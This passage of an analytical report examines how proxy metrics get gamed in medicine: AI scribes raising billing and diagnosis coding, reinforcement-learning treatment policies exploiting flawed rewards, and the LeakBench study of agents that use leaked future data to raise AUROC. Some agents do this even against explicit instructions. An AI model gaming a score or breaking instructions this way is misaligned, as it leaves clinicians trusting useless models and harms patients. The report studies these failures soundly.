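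Without this adjustment, plans would try to avoid people who are ill. But CMS calculates the value of each diagnosis from traditional Medicare, where doctors are paid mostly per procedure and have little reason to list every condition. If a plan records more diagnoses than those doctors would have recorded for the same person, Medicare pays the plan more than it would have spent on that person itself, even if every diagnosis is correct.

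### Diagnoses without treatment

Before AI note-taking, plans already had two productive ways of finding diagnoses. In a health risk assessment, someone asks members about their health at a yearly check-up or on a home visit that the plan often arranges. In a chart review, the plan's staff search existing records for illnesses missing from the doctors' bills. By 2020, some plans and their contractors were already using AI to pick the charts most likely to bring in money.

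Either method can help patients if someone follows up. MedPAC counted the conditions for which it found no other visit or hospital stay in 2022.

| Only source of the diagnosis | Conditions | Members | Payments in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health risk assessment | 5.7 million | 3.5 million | $15 billion |
| Chart review | 9.0 million | 5.8 million | $24 billion |

The combined total is about $34 billion, or 8 per cent of what Medicare paid the plans. It is less than the sum of the two rows, presumably because some conditions count in both. A chart review could also remove mistaken diagnoses, but an earlier federal investigation found that 99 per cent of reviews added diagnoses, according to *OIG* in Becker's Hospital Review.

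*Medicare Advantage*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers a narrower group of diagnoses, those that appeared only in health risk assessments or in chart reviews linked to them. The records showed no other visit, test, procedure or equipment for those illnesses. These diagnoses brought the plans an estimated $7.5 billion for 2023, or about $4,400 for each of 1.7 million people, and twenty companies received 80 per cent of the money. According to ICD10monitor's *New OIG Report on Health Risk Assessments*, 19,000 members had no record of any care in 2022 except a single assessment at home.

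According to the inspector general's office, either the diagnoses were wrong and Medicare overpaid, or people with serious illnesses such as heart failure went without care. But MedPAC finds that the plans' records of care are incomplete, so some patients may have had treatment that nobody reported.

For 2026, MedPAC projects that heavier recording of diagnoses will make plan members' risk scores about 10 per cent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. CMS cuts all the plans' scores by 5.9 per cent to compensate, which still leaves $22 billion in extra payments. The figure was $38 billion in 2023, and it fell mainly because CMS phased in a new formula that removed or limited the diagnoses plans recorded unusually often. For example, plans had reported diabetes with complications far more often than doctors in traditional Medicare did, so CMS now pays the same for diabetes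 with or without complications.

The plans' supporters dispute these estimates. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the difference in recording at only 1.5 to 2 per cent. However, several recent studies that MedPAC reviews produced slightly higher estimates than its own. One study of medical records and laboratory results found that obesity and kidney disease were no more common in the private plans than in traditional Medicare, but another found that obesity appeared 96 per cent more often, and moderate kidney disease 56 per cent, in the data plans submit for payment, which is hard to explain by sicker members.

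### What AI scribes do

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient, picks out what matters clinically, and drafts a note that lists symptoms, diagnoses and medicines. The doctor is supposed to check the draft before signing it. Some products also suggest billing codes. Hospitals can then run separate coding software over the finished record and the test results to find further diagnoses they can bill for. Doctors have adopted scribes quickly. *Beyond human ears* cites one large health system where over 7,000 doctors used them in more than 2.5 million visits within 14 months.

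*Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites independent evaluations in which AI scribes reduced burnout among doctors. The evidence on time savings is less impressive. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* reports that scribes saved one medical group 15,000 hours over 2.5 million uses, or about 22 seconds per use. Some studies have found savings of a few minutes per visit, but *Beyond Time Saved* describes the effect as variable and the research as generally low in quality.

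Vendors increasingly sell scribes as a source of revenue. Dai and colleagues link this partly to competition, because one company now gives its scribe away and the others need to offer more than a transcript. Riverside Health in Virginia reported 11 per cent more billed work, and 14 per cent more diagnoses per visit of the kind that raise Medicare Advantage payments. At Texas Oncology, the average number of diagnoses per note rose from 3.0 to 4.1. These figures come from vendors and their customers, so they may well be flattering. But clinicians whose comments appear in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* gave a similar account. Several doubted that scribes let them see more patients, though many valued the help with coding and complete notes.

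### The UCSF study

The most careful study so far is *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, San Francisco. It followed 1,565 doctors from January 2023 to April 2025 and compared how billing changed among the 698 who began using a scribe with how it changed among the other 867. The two groups had followed similar trends before the scribes arrived.

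Medicare prices doctors' work in relative value units. Doctors with an AI scribe billed 1.81 more units a week, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates, though one vendor advertises $13,000. According to UCSF, billed work rose by 5.8 per cent and visits by 2.8 per cent, so the doctors billed about 2.9 per cent more per visit (1.058 ÷ 1.028 = 1.029). Roughly half of the gain came from the real extra work of seeing more patients, and the dispute is about the half that came from billing more per visit.

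Insurers did not refuse a larger share of these doctors' claims. Becker's Physician Leadership's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* quotes an editorial by two Stanford researchers concluding that scribes can raise revenue "without compromising billing integrity". That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because insurers pay many claims without reading the note, and when they do read it, a fuller note makes the claim easier to defend whether or not the patient's condition was more complicated. Holmgren and colleagues are more cautious and say their data cannot separate extra services or more accurate coding from upcoding, which means billing for more than the visit justified.

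The doctors also chose whether to use a scribe. They all worked for one health system, which was evaluating tools it had introduced. Part of the funding came from a gift by Ken and Kathy Hao to UCSF for monitoring AI in clinical care.

### Visit levels at six health systems

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* uses insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting AI scribes. The table shows the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5.

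| Health system | Returning patients, 2018 | Returning patients, 2024 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

These increases are large, but the study provides little evidence about whether scribes caused them. It has no comparison group, and it begins years before scribes became common. The rules for choosing a level also changed in 2021, midway through the period. Levels were also rising in doctors' offices in general, where Trilliant had earlier found that the share of visits by returning patients billed at level 4 rose from 38.5 per cent in 2018 to 45.0 per cent in 2023.

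Trilliant thinks the software probably corrected years of underbilling by doctors who wrote incomplete notes or feared accusations of fraud. Trilliant's customers are mainly hospitals and health systems, which benefit from that interpretation. Oakes acknowledged in the interview that there was no hard evidence either way.

### Anaemia after childbirth

Insurers have produced the best evidence that payment affects what hospitals record. They usually pay hospitals a fixed amount for each admission, and more if the record includes complications. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) examined hospital claims for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers. They compared how often hospitals recorded anaemia from blood loss in maternity patients with how often the patients received a transfusion.

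| Hospitals | Anaemia, spring 2022 | Anaemia, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia diagnoses grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

They estimate that this one diagnosis added $22 million to spending. About half of the increase could be the first group catching up, because it started roughly four points below the others. Transfusion is also a crude test, since doctors treat most anaemia after childbirth with iron. And a hospital may record more anaemia simply because it has begun to review its maternity charts. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a reply from a coding specialist, points out that such reviews often find this diagnosis, especially after caesareans.

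An audit of one hospital system is harder to dismiss. The share of the system's maternity patients with the diagnosis rose from 2.9 per cent in 2022 to 23.5 per cent in 2024. A Blue Cross insurer reviewed charts with an obstetrician and found that fewer than 20 per cent of the cases met the clinical criteria. But the insurer had a financial interest in the result, and it chose a hospital system that was an extreme case. Wennberg and colleagues do not report how many charts the insurer checked.

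None of this shows that AI was responsible. The researchers inferred its role because the diagnoses increased while hospitals were buying scribes and coding software. They did not compare hospitals that used the software with those that didn't. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, goes further and suggests that AI is driving up costs. HFMA (2026) reports a larger estimate from the association's data company, which attributes $2.3 billion in extra spending over three years to AI-enabled coding. The same caution applies to that estimate.

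### Better notes or bigger bills

Busy doctors leave things out of their notes. If a doctor considered a patient's kidney disease but didn't write it down, a note that includes it is better, and the higher bill follows the existing rules. But an AI scribe can be tuned to produce whatever wording supports a higher billing level, and coding software can propose a diagnosis from one borderline test result. Better records and inflated billing can occur in the same hospital, even in the same note.

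Longer notes and higher bills are consistent with either explanation, so more data on totals will not show which is right. A useful test would compare diagnoses that affect payment with those that don't. A scribe that simply recorded more should increase both by similar proportions. For conditions such as anaemia, researchers could also check the diagnosis against the patient's blood results.

The recordings would be even better evidence, if hospitals keep them. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. Reviewers could assign a billing level from the audio alone, without knowing what the doctor billed or whether a scribe drafted the note. A health system could isolate the software's effect by randomly assigning doctors to a scribe with billing suggestions, a scribe without them, or no scribe.

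Even accurate notes could lead to overpayment. Insurers and Medicare set their prices when notes routinely left things out, so the price of a level 4 visit reflects the patients whose visits doctors used to bill at level 4. If simpler visits now qualify, insurers pay more for the same care. Oakes has asked whether the rules for choosing a level need to change.

### Effects on patients

Higher spending is well documented, at least for Medicare Advantage, and patients pay some of it. Patients who have not met their deductible pay the extra $30 for a level 4 visit themselves. MedPAC estimates that all the extra payments to private plans, including those unrelated to recording, add about $175 a year to each Medicare beneficiary's premiums. Recording accounts for $22 billion of the $76 billion total, so its share of the premium increase would be roughly $50. Private plan members get some of this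 back as extra benefits such as eye and hearing care, but people in traditional Medicare pay the higher premiums without getting them.

A wrong diagnosis can also mislead the next doctor, who may order needless tests or treatment. At the hospital system in the audit, most of the anaemia diagnoses the insurer checked apparently did not belong in the chart, but nobody has reported what happened to those patients. Fuller notes could also help patients, for instance if a doctor notices a neglected condition and treats it earlier.

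The UCSF, Trilliant and Blue Cross studies did not measure patients' health. However much the scribes add to bills, they do not meet the definition of reward hacking that Laidlaw and colleagues use unless someone shows that patients are worse off than before.

### Automatic lowering of billed levels

Insurers have responded with their own software, which reduces the doctor's payment for some claims but doesn't deny it. According to Dai and colleagues, in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. Aetna Better Health has introduced similar reviews.

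The American Hospital Association objects in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that insurers often lower claims without looking at the medical record, then reverse the decision when the hospital appeals. It attributes the rise in billing to older and sicker patients and to changes in the coding rules, and calls the accusations about AI unsubstantiated.

Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims at level 4, of which 80 are correct, and lowers all of them to level 3. At Oakes's prices, the insurer saves $3,000, but $2,400 of that comes from doctors who billed correctly. If an appeal costs more than $30 in staff time, a doctor loses money by appealing a single claim. The policy is hardest on doctors who do the work but write short notes, and it gives them a strong reason to buy a scribe.

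The hospital association also accuses insurers of describing their members as sick when Medicare sets their payments and as healthy when hospitals bill them. Hospitals have an interest in saying so, but insurers do have a financial incentive to do this. In MedPAC's example, a Medicare Advantage plan receives $3,620 when a note adds a diagnosis of vascular disease. If the same note raises the visit's billing level by one, it costs the plan about $30.

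Hospitals and insurers now both use software to optimise the same record. Gale (2026), in *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges*, describes hospitals using it to document how ill their patients are, and insurers using it to audit claims and issue denials. Dai and colleagues expect the early gains to disappear as insurers lower their rates. Small practices and clinics for poor patients, which tend to adopt scribes late, could then face the lower rates without having had the gains. Dai and colleagues propose that insurers publish their criteria for lowering claims and allow appeals, and that doctors actively review each diagnosis before it enters the note.

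Medicare has tightened its rules, mainly against the older methods. Under CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), diagnoses from chart reviews that are not linked to a specific visit will no longer raise payments, except for members who have switched insurers. Diagnoses from audio-only appointments will not count either. CMS kept its reduction in risk scores at 5.9 per cent, the legal minimum. It has not accepted the inspector general's recommendations to restrict and audit diagnoses that come only from home assessments. Diagnoses from ordinary visits still count, including those in notes drafted by an AI scribe.

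## Reinforcement learning for treatment in intensive care

Reinforcement learning software can choose a patient's treatment, whereas AI scribes and billing software affect how a hospital describes the patient. If its reward is a poor proxy for the patient's health, the software can learn to choose treatments that score well but do harm. The evidence for this comes from simulators and old records, not from patients treated by the software.

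### The AI Clinician

Sepsis can progress to septic shock, in which intravenous fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure. Doctors then add vasopressors, drugs that raise it by narrowing the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40 per cent of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors. Similar patients therefore receive quite different doses, which a learning system can compare.

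The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, developed it from the records of 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one American teaching hospital. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, explain its design, which has these parts:

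- The state summarises the patient's condition over four hours. It draws on 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses. An algorithm sorted all the readings into 750 groups of similar cases, and each group is one state.
- An action is one of 25 dose combinations, from five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor.
- The policy assigns one of these combinations to each state.
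- The reward is +100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 if the patient dies. The software earns nothing in between.
- The discount factor, γ, is 0.99, so a reward loses 1 per cent of its value for every four-hour step of delay.

The software first counts how often patients in each state moved to each other state after a given dose. It can then work backwards from the outcomes. If V(s′) is the value of the next state, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of reaching it from state s after action a, the value of that dose is

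Q(s, a) = γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Suppose a patient can move to a better state worth 40 or a worse one worth −20. On a low dose of vasopressor, the chance of the better state is 70 per cent, so the dose is worth 0.99 × (0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 20) = 21.8. On a higher dose, the chance is 80 per cent, so that dose is worth 27.7. The software switches to the higher dose, recalculates the value of every state, and repeats this until no switch improves the result.

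Offline reinforcement learning spares patients trial and error because the software learns from past records. However, the software cannot find out the effects of doses that no patient received.

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the test data received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and would have received them 30 per cent of the time under its policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and it rose as the gap widened. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of the AI's policy at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9, on the scale from −100 to 100.

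The pattern in mortality has another possible explanation. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons their records only partly capture. If doctors give unusual doses to patients who are doing unusually badly, departing from the recommended dose will look dangerous even if following it is no better.

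Russell Jeter and colleagues objected in 2019 that some of the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients were clinically implausible. A method like this can easily produce such advice, because a rare dose given to a handful of patients who happened to survive can look like the best choice for everyone in the same state. Dividing patients into more states would separate them better but leave fewer patients in each. Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged that the software had used some laboratory results before doctors could have seen them. A 2019 follow-up by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, provided further details for the two very different research communities that the work had brought together.

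### Estimating a policy's value from old records

No hospital had followed the AI Clinician's policy, so the estimate of 84.5 came from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, looks for patients who happened to receive the treatment that the new policy would have given, and gives them extra weight. A patient's weight is the product, over all the steps in the record, of

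(new policy's probability of giving that dose) ÷ (doctors' probability of giving that dose)

If the new policy would certainly have given the dose, and doctors gave it half the time, the patient's weight doubles at that step. If the new policy would never have given it, the weight falls to zero and the patient drops out of the calculation.

The AI Clinician's records cover up to 72 hours, or 18 steps. If doctors choose the recommended combination half the time, the chance of a match at all 18 steps is 1 in 262,144. A database of 79,073 such records would probably contain no full match. Many real records are shorter, and evaluators can let the new policy vary its doses slightly so that near-matches count. Even so, a few patients can account for most of the weight in the estimate.

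Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If one patient in a group of ten has a weight of 90 and the others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample is 99² ÷ 8,109, or 1.2 patients. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots in stroke patients, the estimate for one policy rested on an effective sample of 93.6 patients out of 44,894, or 0.2 per cent. A common rule of thumb is at least 10 per cent. Two methods of estimating the policy's benefit gave results that differed by 0.055, above the study's limit of 0.02. With a reward corrected for confounding, the difference fell to 0.007.

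Omer Gottesman and colleagues had already given this warning about sepsis in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They tried four modern forms of importance sampling on the problem and judged them all unreliable.

The AI Clinician's reported figures look suspicious. Over a full 72-hour record, discounting reduces a survivor's reward of 100 to about 84 (100 × 0.99¹⁷). In the test data 16.4 per cent of patients died in hospital, so the average should be about 84 × (0.836 − 0.164), or 57, which matches the reported value of the doctors' policy. The same calculation gives 84 only if every patient survives. Shorter records are discounted less, so the average could reach the 84.5 estimated for the AI's policy even with a few deaths, but that estimate still implies that better doses would have prevented nearly all the deaths. More likely, the estimate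 rested on a small number of matching patients, almost all of whom had survived.

A fragile estimate of how well a policy works is a proxy that developers can exploit without meaning to. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 candidate models and kept the one with the best estimate. Suppose 500 policies are all exactly as good as the doctors, with 80 per cent of patients surviving under each, and each estimate effectively rests on ten patients. For any one policy, the chance that all ten survived is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, so about 54 of the policies will appear to save everyone, and picking the highest score will mostly reward luck.

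The researchers sensibly ranked the candidate policies by the lower end of each confidence interval instead of the average, and tested the top policy on data from other hospitals. New data can show that a policy scored well by chance, but only if enough patients were treated as the policy recommends. If records at every hospital lack the same information about why doctors chose a dose, the new data will have the same bias and won't help.

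Riachi and colleagues describe a clearer failure in a 2019 study by Li-Fang Cheng and colleagues, who trained software to decide when intensive care patients needed blood tests. The study used importance sampling to compare the software with doctors and with random choices. One random policy ordered a test only 1 per cent of the time, yet the study estimated that it would have produced more information than the doctors, who ordered more tests. A likely cause is that tests were rare in the data, so the model of the doctors' behaviour was poor and distorted the importance sampling weights.

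### Why designers add hourly rewards

A single reward after 90 days gives software little information about which of a patient's many doses made a difference. The outcome also depends on how sick the patient was, so some may survive poor treatment while others die despite excellent care. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, based on vital signs or a severity score. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes combining these with the final reward as the usual way to compensate for delayed outcomes.

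But the short-term rewards can mislead the software. In 2017 Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues trained sepsis software with a reward that penalised high or rising organ failure scores. The resulting policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severely ill patients. Gottesman and colleagues suggested that aggressive treatment earned penalties because severely ill patients in the records had received it and still had high scores. On their account, the records included no similar patients whom doctors had left untreated, so the software could not learn that withholding treatment would be worse.

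The blood test study had a similar weakness. Its penalty for organ failure made frequent testing look harmful, because doctors test the sickest patients most often. Riachi and colleagues also warn that software that decides when to test could avoid the penalty for a worsening infection by never ordering blood tests.

Hourly rewards can also make delay profitable. Suppose the software earns 1 point for every hour in which a patient is stable and 50 points when the patient leaves intensive care, with a discount factor of 0.99 per hour. The patient is already stable. The software can wean the patient off the ventilator and have them ready to leave after 24 hours, or it can leave the settings alone and keep them for ten days. For a stay of T hours, it earns

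(1 − 0.99ᵀ) ÷ (1 − 0.99) + 50 × 0.99ᵀ

| Plan | Hourly bonuses | Discharge reward | Total with bonuses | Total with reward for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave after 24 hours | 21.4 | 39.3 | 60.7 | −20.7 |
| Leave after 240 hours | 91.0 | 4.5 | 95.5 | −55.5 |

With hourly bonuses, the longer stay scores nearly 35 points more, though it doesn't benefit the patient. Keeping a patient stable indefinitely would score 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100 points, so delaying discharge increases the total whenever the reward for discharge is below 100. The designer could raise that reward, but setting it too high might cause the software to discharge patients too soon.

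A better solution is to reward the change in a health score instead of its level. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add the following term to an existing reward without changing which policy is best:

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The function Φ, called the potential, can be any score of the patient's condition. Over a whole stay, every score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting score is left, as long as the potential counts as zero after discharge. If the patient in the example starts with a score of 60, both plans lose 60 points, as the last column of the table shows. Waiting changes from a 35-point gain to a 35-point loss, the same result as with the discharge reward alone. The software also cannot gain points by letting a patient deteriorate and then rescuing them, because it loses as many points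 during the decline as it earns during the recovery.

Riachi and colleagues point out that the rewards Raghu's team used did not have this form. The theorem therefore did not apply, and the rewards could change which treatment scored best.

### medR and the stability bonus

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, used real records and report behaviour similar to the ten-day plan. Their system, medR, has a language model choose the most important clinical measurements and write the code for a reward function. They used it to train policies for sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis, and compared these with policies trained on earlier, hand-written rewards. They report that software given both hourly rewards and a reward for survival learned to accumulate "stability bonuses" by keeping patients safe but not improving, instead of moving them towards discharge.

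This is plausible, but Xu and colleagues inferred it from scores and did not observe any patient, real or simulated, treated under such a policy. Part of their evidence is that the combined rewards scored badly on efficiency, the correlation between the reward for each past patient and how much that patient improved relative to the doses given. But doctors treated those patients, so the result shows that the rewards could be hacked, not that a policy hacked them. Efficiency was also one of the criteria for choosing medR's reward functions, so medR could be expected to do well on it.

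The rest of the evidence is off-policy evaluation, in which a higher score is better.

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Trained on survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Trained on survival and hourly rewards | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR, with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Xu and colleagues cite the ventilation and dialysis scores as proof of reward hacking. medR clearly outscores the combined reward in ventilation, but in dialysis, with only 857 patients, the two are practically tied and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The combined reward also scores far above the doctors in all three tasks, which does not fit the formal definition of reward hacking. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reward used for scoring, so the comparison itself relies on a proxy.

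medR's reward for each hour is

γ × Φ(next state, next hour) − Φ(current state, current hour) − λ × (cost of the doses)

In Xu and colleagues' sepsis example, Φ combines six measurements, including blood pressure, heart rate and urine output. Older readings count for less, so a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago has about 14 per cent of its original weight. This would reduce the advantage of not testing, the problem that Riachi and colleagues feared. The whole potential also halves every 48 hours, to discourage long stays.

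The formula resembles the one in the theorem but departs from it in two ways. The theorem protects an existing reward, and medR has none. Xu and colleagues removed survival from the reward because they doubt that it defines good treatment, and used it only to check the candidate reward functions. With nothing underneath, the potential becomes the goal. Once the hourly terms cancel, the software earns

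γᵀ × Φ(final state, T) − Φ(first state, 0) − (total discounted cost of the doses)

The software is therefore trained to produce good readings at the end of the stay. In CAST, patients had good readings on their heart monitors but died more often. The formula also casts doubt on the claim that the shrinking potential forces the software to stabilise patients early. If two patients leave after 48 hours in the same condition, the potential adds the same amount to the software's reward for each, even if one recovered in hour 5 and the other in hour 45. It rewards a shorter stay instead, and Zhao warns that rewards based on length of stay can encourage premature discharge.

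The other departure is the penalty for doses, which is meant to change the best policy. Without it, software might mask a patient's decline with ever larger doses. But the penalty can also be too high. In the published example, an hour of both drugs at the top dose loses 0.5 points before any weighting, while perfect, fresh readings after two days add at most about 0.31 (0.5 × 0.99⁴⁸), so withholding drugs could easily score higher. The policies trained with medR gave lower doses than those trained on hand-written rewards. Xu and colleagues count this as a success, but no one can tell from old records whether the lower doses would have spared patients side effects or left them undertreated.

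### Insulin in a simulator

Researchers can run a policy in a simulator and see what happens to the patient. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with an extension of a US Food and Drug Administration-approved simulator of type 1 diabetes. The policy monitored a simulated patient's blood glucose and decided how much insulin to give. The true reward was a standard measure of health risk, while the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. They trained the base policy to imitate an established insulin controller, and the proxy and the true reward were correlated under that policy.

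The table shows the true reward, in thousands. Figures closer to zero mean less risk to the patient.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no limits | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a limit on changes in dosing | −74.8 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a limit on changes in glucose levels and dosing together | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

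Without limits, the software made the simulated patient's health risk about eight times as high as under ordinary control. This meets the formal definition of reward hacking, and unlike medR's stability bonuses, it is visible in what happened to the patient.

The obvious remedy is to keep each dose close to what the usual controller would give, but this did not improve on the base policy. Slightly less insulin at each step looks like a small change. Over many steps, though, the shortfalls add up and glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised a different kind of departure from normal practice, which was how far the overall mix of glucose levels and doses moved from the usual one:

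maximise (proxy reward) − λ × √χ²

χ² is the distance measure also used in their limit on the damage from optimising a proxy. The penalty is large for software that lets glucose reach levels the usual controller rarely allows, even if each step that led there was small. With this penalty, the policy was safer than the base policy and achieved 86 per cent of the improvement possible with the true reward, although it was still optimising the proxy.

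The true reward depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, λ. It was −164.0 at the weakest setting tested and −113.3 at the strongest, both worse than the base policy. The best setting gave −47.6, and the researchers could identify it because the simulator gave them the true reward. A hospital would have to choose λ without knowing the true reward. The researchers' theory offers a formula for λ, but it requires knowing the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. They also adjusted the training so that hacking would occur when no limits were applied, so the experiment shows how hacking can happen but doesn't measure how often it would.

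Many offline systems already stay close to recorded practice. For instance, the sepsis and ventilation policies in the medR study used a method that largely restricts software to doses doctors have given in similar situations. Such methods are mainly meant to avoid guesses about treatments with no data. Laidlaw and colleagues treat a wrong reward as a separate problem from missing data, and did not test whether these methods also prevent reward hacking.

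### From records to patients

Zhao's review orders the evidence for such systems into stages. A developer first has to define the problem sensibly, then show that it can be answered from the records, estimate the policy's value, and test how the policy performs with different rewards, patients and hospitals. After that, the developer studies the policy in real care and monitors it after launch. Zhao finds that most research stops at the retrospective stages. Intensive care studies typically train a policy on one or two databases and report estimated returns, and few test a policy in practice.

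Most of the systems in the review that have been used with people are for less dangerous decisions. HeartSteps, which encourages physical activity through a phone, helped to establish trials that repeatedly randomise the prompts each person receives. Its reward is a short-term change in behaviour, and Zhao cautions that whether this leads to lasting health is a separate question. Brett Moore, Larry Pyeatt and Anthony Doufas tested software that controlled the anaesthetic propofol, but in volunteers rather than critically ill patients. Clinicians have at least seen the AI Clinician's recommendations. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes a research tool that displays them alongside historical patient data, built to study whether clinicians would accept such advice.

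A cautious next step for an intensive care system is a silent trial, in which the software recommends doses for current patients but nobody acts on them. Doctors could find implausible doses this way without risk to anyone. A silent trial would not show whether patients would do better on the recommended doses. That would take a controlled trial that measures survival as well as the vital signs the software was rewarded for.

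Zhao also advises designers not to rely on large penalties to rule out dangerous treatments, because gains elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. Suppose a dose has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that carries a penalty of 1,000 points. The expected penalty is 10 points, so the software will choose that dose whenever it gains more than 10 points elsewhere. A fixed rule that removes the dose from the list of actions prevents the software from choosing it, however large the gain.

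## Language models and agents that optimise medical scores

An AI agent can now build a clinical risk model on its own. Given a table of hospital records and a score to maximise, it writes and runs code, chooses which columns the model will use, and submits the result. Unlike dosing software, the agent does not treat patients, but a hospital might trust a model whose high score doesn't reflect how well it works in practice. Language models face similar incentives when developers reward them for correct diagnoses, for meeting written criteria or for pleasing users.

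### Predicting with information from the future

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate, at admission, how likely a patient is to die during the stay. Its past records include the length of each stay, which is informative because a patient who dies on the second day has a short one. But nobody knows the length of a stay at admission, so a model that relies on it will do well on old records and be useless for new patients. This is called prediction-time leakage, the use of information that does not yet exist when the prediction must be made. The AI Clinician had a milder version of the problem because it used laboratory results too early.

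Two scores are common for models that predict which patients will die. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died got a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) is the average share of flagged patients who died, taken as the model flags more patients until it has flagged everyone who died. Random guessing gives about the death rate, so 0.02 if 2 per cent of patients die.

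AUROC and AUPRC can differ widely when deaths are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients die. One model ranks those 20 at the top and scores 1 on both measures. Another ranks 20 survivors first and the 20 who died next. Its AUROC is 0.98, because each patient who died outranks 960 of the 980 survivors, but its AUPRC is only 0.32. Leakage that turned the second model into the first would therefore barely change the AUROC.

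### LeakBench

Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, tested whether agents avoid this mistake. Their main experiment used synthetic records from several hospitals, with a death rate of about 8 per cent. The leaked information was length of stay, procedures, and complications that began after admission. They also used real records from MIMIC-IV, a research database with 430,731 admissions to one American hospital, and from 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals.

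The table shows how many of ten runs on the synthetic data used at least one leaking column.

| Instruction to the agent | DeepSeek V3, August | GPT-4o, August | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise AUROC | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a warning that a checker will look for leaks | 5 | 0 | Not run | Not run |
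| Maximise AUROC, with feedback from the checker and a chance to revise | 0 | 0 | Not run | Not run |

The first two rows describe different failures. In the first, the agent did what the instruction asked, and the fault lies in the objective, which didn't specify when the hospital would need the prediction. In the second, the agent broke an explicit instruction, which is closer to gaming. Bao and colleagues distinguish the two and use "reward hacking" descriptively, without attributing intent.

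It is more worrying when models break an explicit instruction, but the evidence for this is weaker. It happened only in the August runs, for which the full logs no longer exist. The September models followed the instruction every time, although ten clean runs are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31 per cent. The models, their interfaces and parts of the test setup changed between the two months, so it is unclear whether newer models are better at following the instruction. In the first September batch, 7 of DeepSeek's 10 answers to the unconstrained task were unreadable. The researchers then ran a second batch in which DeepSeek had more steps. They chose the second batch as their main result after seeing the first, but the readable answers in the first showed the same pattern.

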